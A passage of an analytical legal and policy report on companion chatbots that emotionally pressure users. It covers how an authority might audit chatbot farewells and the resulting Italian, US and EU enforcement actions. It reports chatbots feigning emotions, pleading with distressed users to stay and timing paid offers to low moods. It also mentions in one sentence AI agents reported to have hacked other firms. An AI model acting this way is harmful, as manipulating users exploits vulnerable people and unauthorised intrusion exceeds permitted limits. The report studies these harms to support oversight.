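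If the chatbot pleads with 45 per cent of distressed users and 30 per cent of the others, an authority needs about 160 conversations per group (7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225). If the rates are 35 and 30 per cent, it needs about 1,370 (7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025). These rates are invented, but they fall within the range the farewell audit found in real apps. A small team could run the first test in a few days, but the second would need automation.

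The 160 conversations should all be different. Running a single pair of scripts 160 times would show precisely how the chatbot treats that pair, but little about how it behaves in other conversations.

Coding errors further raise the number of conversations needed. If the coders catch 85 per cent of real appeals and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless replies, the measured gap shrinks from 15 points to about 11, and the authority needs around 290 conversations per group. Errors that differ between the groups are much worse, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the chatbot pleads with 30 per cent of both groups and the coders catch every plea but sometimes mistake sympathy for pleading. If they wrongly flag 30 per cent of the harmless replies to distressed users and 10 per cent of those to other users, they will report a gap of 14 points.

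A real difference would prove that the chatbot adapts its farewells to distress. It would not prove distortion or harm, because no real person made a decision or was hurt. To prove those, the authority would still need the company's product tests or a study of real users. Finding no difference would not clear the company either. A chatbot that pleads with 45 per cent of users, distressed or not, is using an ordinary dark pattern, which may be unlawful even without emotional adaptation.

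New accounts also have no history, so to test the effect of memory, the authority would have to build up each persona over several weeks. Even 160 conversations per group would then be a lot of work.

### Telling support from exploitation

The company could reasonably answer a positive result by arguing that when someone who sounds desperate says goodbye, a good friend asks whether they are safe and perhaps keeps them talking.

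Adaptation can also make it easier for a user to leave a chat. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a stress-management chatbot receives a description of how the user rated her mood before the session. When the user writes that the exercise is not helping, or the chatbot's reply refers to her feeling better, the software adds a line telling her she may end the chat now.

So the coders should record the kind of appeal they see. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, proposes helpful criteria: the chatbot should be warm but honest about not being human, let conversations end naturally, and never imply that it has needs the user must satisfy. By these criteria, a chatbot supports a desperate user when it asks whether she is safe and gives her a crisis number, but not when it tells her that its nights are long without her, however sad she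 sounds.

Many replies will fall in between. The judging instructions in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), another benchmark, list "I'm always here for you" as an engagement hook, along with making users feel guilty for being away. But that sentence may be the kindest reply available when said once to a frightened person, so the coders should not automatically count it as a hook.

Adding a second goodbye to the test would help with the doubtful cases. After the user has said that she is safe and is going to bed, a supportive chatbot has no reason to keep her talking, so another appeal to stay is hard to defend as care.

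Testers could also vary something that matters to the company but not to the user's welfare. For example, they could send the same distressed messages from accounts that renew tomorrow and accounts that renew in eleven months. Concern for a user's safety should not depend on her billing date, so if emotional appeals became more frequent just before renewal, the company would struggle to explain them as kindness.

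## Enforcement: what authorities and courts have done about companion chatbots

As far as public reports show, no authority had applied the AI Act's manipulation ban or its exploitation ban to a chatbot by 5 December 2026. National authorities can investigate without announcing it, so a case may already be under way. The bans had applied for 22 months by then, and for the last 16 of those months authorities had been able to impose fines.

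The Act's first prominent enforcement concerns hacking by AI agents rather than manipulation of users. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms. Euronews (2026) headlined its article on the same events *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

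Companion chatbots have still caused their makers plenty of legal trouble, almost all of it under other laws.

### Who enforces the AI Act's bans

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful, are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5. Each member state had to name at least one by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Denmark had passed its law that May. Ireland divided the work among its existing regulators. Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency, although its data protection authority had by then spent more than two years on a case against a companion chatbot. Finding people who can interpret a training reward takes longer than naming an authority.

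The European Commission's AI Office has a narrower role. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm WSGR notes. Those duties are separate from the bans in Article 5. The AI Office can also supervise a finished system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. If the example assistant runs on another company's model, a national authority would be responsible for it.

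An authority in any member state where people can use the chatbot may investigate, even if the company has its office elsewhere. If the company does not correct a breach, the authority can restrict the chatbot or withdraw it from the national market. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states. For a breach of Article 5, they have 30 days to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate measures too. Otherwise, the Commission has 60 days to decide.

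In theory, one well-staffed authority could get a chatbot off the whole EU market within a few months of finding a breach. Collecting a fine from a small company in California would be harder.

### Replika in Italy

The best-known European case against a companion chatbot concerns Replika and began before the AI Act existed. Replika is run by Luka, a San Francisco company, and lets people create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka presented it as a way to improve users' mood and emotional well-being.

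Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated Luka after reading press reports and making its own checks. On 2 February 2023 it issued an urgent order limiting Luka's use of Italian users' data, and Luka blocked the service in Italy. That June the Garante suspended the order on six conditions, none of which concerned how the chatbot kept adults talking. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025) lists the conditions. Luka had to show people an updated privacy policy before they registered, put an age gate on its sign-up pages, stop children from immediately trying again with a different date of birth, and make data rights easy to exercise. It also had to submit plans for keeping out minors and for letting users report inappropriate replies.

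The final decision followed on 10 April 2025. The published text omits the amount of the fine, but Garante privacy's *AI*, the press release that announced it that May, gives it as €5 million. The Garante found three main failings as of February 2023:

- **Legal basis.** Luka had not identified the legal grounds on which it used people's data for its various purposes.
- **Transparency.** The privacy policy did not clearly explain essential matters such as the purposes, how long Luka kept data, and transfers outside the EU.
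- **Age checks.** Luka said Replika was for adults, but asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It had no way to block users who said they were children.

Some of these problems remained after the investigation. The 2024 privacy policy was still available only in English, and a child could get past the 24-hour wait by using incognito mode and another email address.

The decision criticises Replika's replies that were unsuitable for children and other vulnerable users, including sexually explicit ones, but treats them as a consequence of missing age checks. It contains no finding that Replika pressured users to stay or exploited their attachment.

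Luka told the Garante that the company refined its language model using users' reactions, such as "like" and "love", their ratings of conversations as happy, neutral or sad, and short excerpts from the conversations. Someone investigating manipulation under Article 5 of the AI Act would next need to find out which behaviour those signals had rewarded. The Garante was concerned with whether Luka handled the data lawfully, and it opened a second investigation into data use over the system's whole life cycle.

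The Garante enforces data protection law, so its decision to bring a GDPR case is little evidence of whether manipulation law would have worked. But the GDPR also offered a ground closer to manipulation. Its first principle requires companies to process data fairly, as well as lawfully and transparently, and European guidance on privacy by design treats exploiting people's vulnerabilities as a question of fairness. The Garante found breaches only of lawfulness and transparency, so its fine is not a precedent for treating emotional pressure as illegal, even under the GDPR.

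The case also came close to a jurisdictional dispute. In cross-border cases, the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads, and Luka initially said it had a single establishment in the Netherlands. EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, nevertheless lists the decision as a national case. Luka appealed, and no ruling has been reported.

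### The American complaint about the same product

In January 2025, three advocacy groups (the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project) sent the FTC the 67-page complaint that did allege manipulation, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

Part of the complaint is about ordinary false advertising, such as unsupported claims about Replika's health benefits and allegedly misleading testimonials. The rest is about Replika's design, which the groups argued sent intimate messages early on to make users attached, fostered emotional dependence, and promoted the paid version at emotionally or sexually charged moments. The last allegation resembles the example assistant's conduct (b), the offer timed to a low mood.

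The FTC has announced no action in response. It does not have to answer complaints from the public and usually keeps investigations confidential, so its silence does not mean it has cleared Luka. The groups cannot sue under Section 5 themselves. Italy's fine concerned the same product, but only the American complaint relied on manipulation.

### The FTC's information orders

In September 2025 the agency began collecting evidence about the industry by ordering seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Luka.

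Several of the FTC's questions would be useful in a manipulation case, including how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. Complete answers could show whether a company had measured the effect of its retention appeals. But the orders focus on children and teenagers, and the FTC issued them under a power meant for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. It can still bring a case if a study turns up something unlawful.

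The FTC's report on its study of the chatbot industry was still forthcoming in June 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said then that the study would inform the agency's enforcement strategy, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). By early December, there was no public sign of the report or of an FTC case against a companion-chatbot company.

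### The states

State attorneys general have done more. They enforce their own states' consumer laws, many of which resemble the federal ban on deceptive practices, and they can usually seek penalties without waiting for the FTC to act.

In December 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened investigations into Character.AI and fourteen other companies under two state laws, one on children's online safety and one on data privacy. PPC Land dates a second investigation, into Meta and Character.AI, to August 2025. The attorney general described its subject as deceptive mental health services for children.

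On 23 October 2026 Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the petition is about safety, but Texas also claims that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" to win users' trust and keep them engaged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). An authority would make nearly the same argument about conduct (a), in which the example assistant tells its user that the nights are long without her. OpenAI could reply that no reasonable adult believes ChatGPT has emotions, and a Texas court may have to decide whether that is a valid defense.

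Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). When Texas sued, Paxton was running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's main competitors (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). That is a reason to read the petition sceptically, though a court will judge the claim on its merits.

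Nine days earlier, eight other states had sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had done the same in June. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better read as a single legal theory than as independent judgments about the evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies unfounded claims of safety as the main charge. The states also cite flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency, but they could win without proving manipulation.

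This order of priorities makes sense for a prosecutor. A company's public statement that its product is safe is easy to find and quote, and the state can compare it with what the company's staff knew. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot's apparent affection changed what people did.

### Character.AI in court

The most important private case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had close ties to the company.

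Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, and deceptive and unfair practices under Florida law. She also sued under product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries that defective products cause. She alleged that the app's design was dangerous for children and that the company had failed to warn of the danger.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. Judge Anne Conway refused most of the request on 21 May 2025. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the claim under Florida's consumer law to proceed, as well as the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. She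 dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The ruling came at a stage when a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. It did not establish that chatbots have no free-speech protection or that Character.AI was defective, although reports sometimes imply that it did. The company could have raised free speech again later, and Garcia still had to prove that the design caused her son's death.

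She never had to, because in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not publish. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases, though some of the children in these lawsuits survived. Mills also concludes that the settlements, the Italian fine and the FTC complaint establish "concrete legal liability" for emotionally designed products, which is too strong. A settlement is a contract between the parties. It includes no ruling on whether the app was defective or what caused a death, and it binds no other court. Even the May 2025 ruling binds no other judge, although lawyers in later cases can cite it as persuasive authority.

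The settlements do attach a financial cost to the risk, at least for the companies that paid them. They may lead a cautious company to change its product's design, but they don't establish whether the law allows a competitor's chatbot to plead with users to stay.

### What product liability can reach

Product liability starts from an injury, so a plaintiff does not have to show that the company used a manipulative technique, that she bought anything, or that a particular message changed a particular decision. If an app kept a distressed child in an escalating relationship for months without any safeguard, the missing safeguard may be the defect. Product liability therefore avoids several difficulties in the consumer-law and AI Act tests. It also compensates the plaintiff, whereas a fine goes to the state.

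The drawback is that the injury must be serious and must already have happened. American courts are generally reluctant to compensate purely emotional harm, so a woman who has lost touch with her friends would probably have no claim. Causation is also hard to prove in suicide cases, because the company will point to other problems in the person's life.

Judge Conway's distinction between the app and its expressions is also hard to apply. The sentence "the nights are long without you" is an expression, but a training process that makes the chatbot say it more often because it keeps people subscribed is part of the app's design. A lawyer for the woman in our example would challenge the training process, and the company would answer that she was really complaining about the words. The settlement left that argument unresolved.

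Europe will soon have a similar law, a new Product Liability Directive covering software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health, so loneliness without a recognised medical condition would not qualify. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they may presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. A user who developed clinical depression could therefore have a better chance of proving her case than under many older national rules. But under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so European courts may face the same dispute about words and design.

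### When the company fails first

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking that any sale of the business protect children and consumers. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that the states' investigation had identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations.

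The notice protected the states' right to object to a sale later. It was not a lawsuit or a formal objection, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains. The states worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' use of the chatbot. A court order or a regulator's decision could have made those limits compulsory, but no authority had obtained one in time.

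By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its users' chats on 1 December, including those of 2.1 million minors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The only bidder the company had disclosed was formed a day before it was selected.

Bankruptcy makes manipulation cases harder to pursue. A company that is running out of money may sell its chat logs and product tests, or stop paying to store them. It may also leave most of a penalty unpaid. If authorities wait years for better evidence about companion chatbots, the company and its records may no longer exist.

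### Gaps in jurisdiction

The Commission's case against TikTok showed that the Digital Services Act can address harm that builds up gradually. But the Act's strongest rules don't cover most companion chatbots, because of the type of service they are and because they have too few users.

A private chat with a bot will often not count as an "online platform". An app that also lets people publish characters for others to use may be a platform for that part of its service, but it is unclear whether its private chats would count too.

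On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, far above the 45 million threshold. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to start assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT creates, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Slaughter and May gives the deadline as January 2027.

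The designation matters because it carries the same duties that the Commission used against TikTok. Under those duties, an authority that could show ChatGPT was encouraging emotional dependence would not need to prove that it had distorted any particular user's decision. OpenAI might argue that confiding in ChatGPT has nothing to do with using a search engine, and the Commission would then have to defend its classification. Article 25, the ban on manipulative interfaces, would not apply because it covers online platforms, and ChatGPT is designated as a search engine.

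A smaller companion app gets none of this attention. The example assistant does not search the web or have 45 million European users, so it fits neither category. A companion app may therefore have fewer duties under the Digital Services Act than a general assistant that people mostly use for work, even though its users have a closer emotional relationship with it.

EU consumer law covers small companies, but national authorities enforce it. When a practice affects several countries, they can coordinate an investigation and ask the company to change its behaviour. They handled Amazon's Prime cancellation pages this way in 2022, without a fine. If a company refuses, the authorities still have to impose penalties under their national laws.

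The Commission has proposed a Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, COM(2026) 1120, that would let it act directly in some cross-border cases. This could help when a chatbot is available in 27 countries but no national authority treats it as a priority. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal, which would change who enforces the rules on manipulation but would not make distortion easier to prove.

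### Two explanations for the thin record

| Action | Legal grounds | Role of emotional manipulation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian decision on Replika, 2025 | GDPR: legal basis, transparency, age checks | Not a ground | €5m fine, under appeal |
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika, 2025 | FTC Act | Central, with false advertising | No public action |
| FTC information orders, 2025 | Power to conduct studies | Questions about profiting from engagement | No report published, as far as is known |
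| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Product liability, negligence, Florida consumer law | Part of the alleged facts | Settled in January 2026 |
| Eight states against OpenAI, 2026 | Mainly state consumer law | Supports claims about safety | Pending |
| Texas against OpenAI, 2026 | State consumer and child-safety laws | One allegation among several | Pending |

The table is consistent with the view that manipulation law does not fit these products. When authorities and plaintiffs had a choice, they mostly relied on grounds other than manipulation. Nobody has won a manipulation case over these products under the EU's consumer rules or the FTC Act, and the newness of the AI Act cannot explain this, because both laws are much older than companion chatbots. None of the public actions in the table centres on an adult whose main harm was losing her friends, which is the kind of case critics say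 the older tests miss.

But the record fits the other explanation at least as well. The Garante needed more than two years to fine a company for failings partly visible on its sign-up page, and a case about six months of private conversation would take longer. Several member states were late to name authorities to enforce the AI Act. American states began acting against chatbot companies in large numbers only in 2026, after years of litigation against social media companies. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the August settlement with Meta encouraged them, and many of their claims against OpenAI follow the same pattern.

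Authorities also have good reason to bring the easiest charge, even when a harder one is available. An investigator can confirm in five minutes that an age check is missing. Once that is enough for a fine, spending another year investigating emotional dependence may look like a poor use of staff. The resulting decisions are better evidence of how authorities choose cases than of how a court would rule on a manipulation claim.

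For the AI Act, lack of time and staff is the better explanation so far. It is less convincing for older consumer law, especially for conduct (c), because even with double the budget, every authority would still struggle to link a slow change in someone's life to a decision about a product.

The pending American cases may help show whether the problem is the law or the proof. If OpenAI asks a court to dismiss the Texas allegation about false emotions, the judge will generally have to take the alleged facts as true. A dismissal because ChatGPT's claims of emotion could not mislead a reasonable user would therefore point to a problem with the law. If the allegation survives but fails at trial because Texas cannot show how often ChatGPT made those claims, or whether they affected anyone, the problem would be proof.

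The FTC's study could provide a different test. If its report showed that companies measured how well emotional appeals retained users and kept using the ones that worked, the agency would have much of the evidence that outsiders lack. If it still brought no case, it would need to explain whether the obstacle was the substantial-injury test, a shortage of lawyers, or a political decision to leave the industry alone.

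In Europe, lawmakers might learn most from a case that an authority closes without finding a breach. If the authority had obtained the logs, training rewards and product tests, and found that a chatbot pressured lonely users, but still concluded that the conditions of Article 5 were not met, lawmakers would know which condition to change. Authorities often close investigations without publishing their reasons, but it would be worth publishing them for the first few chatbot cases.
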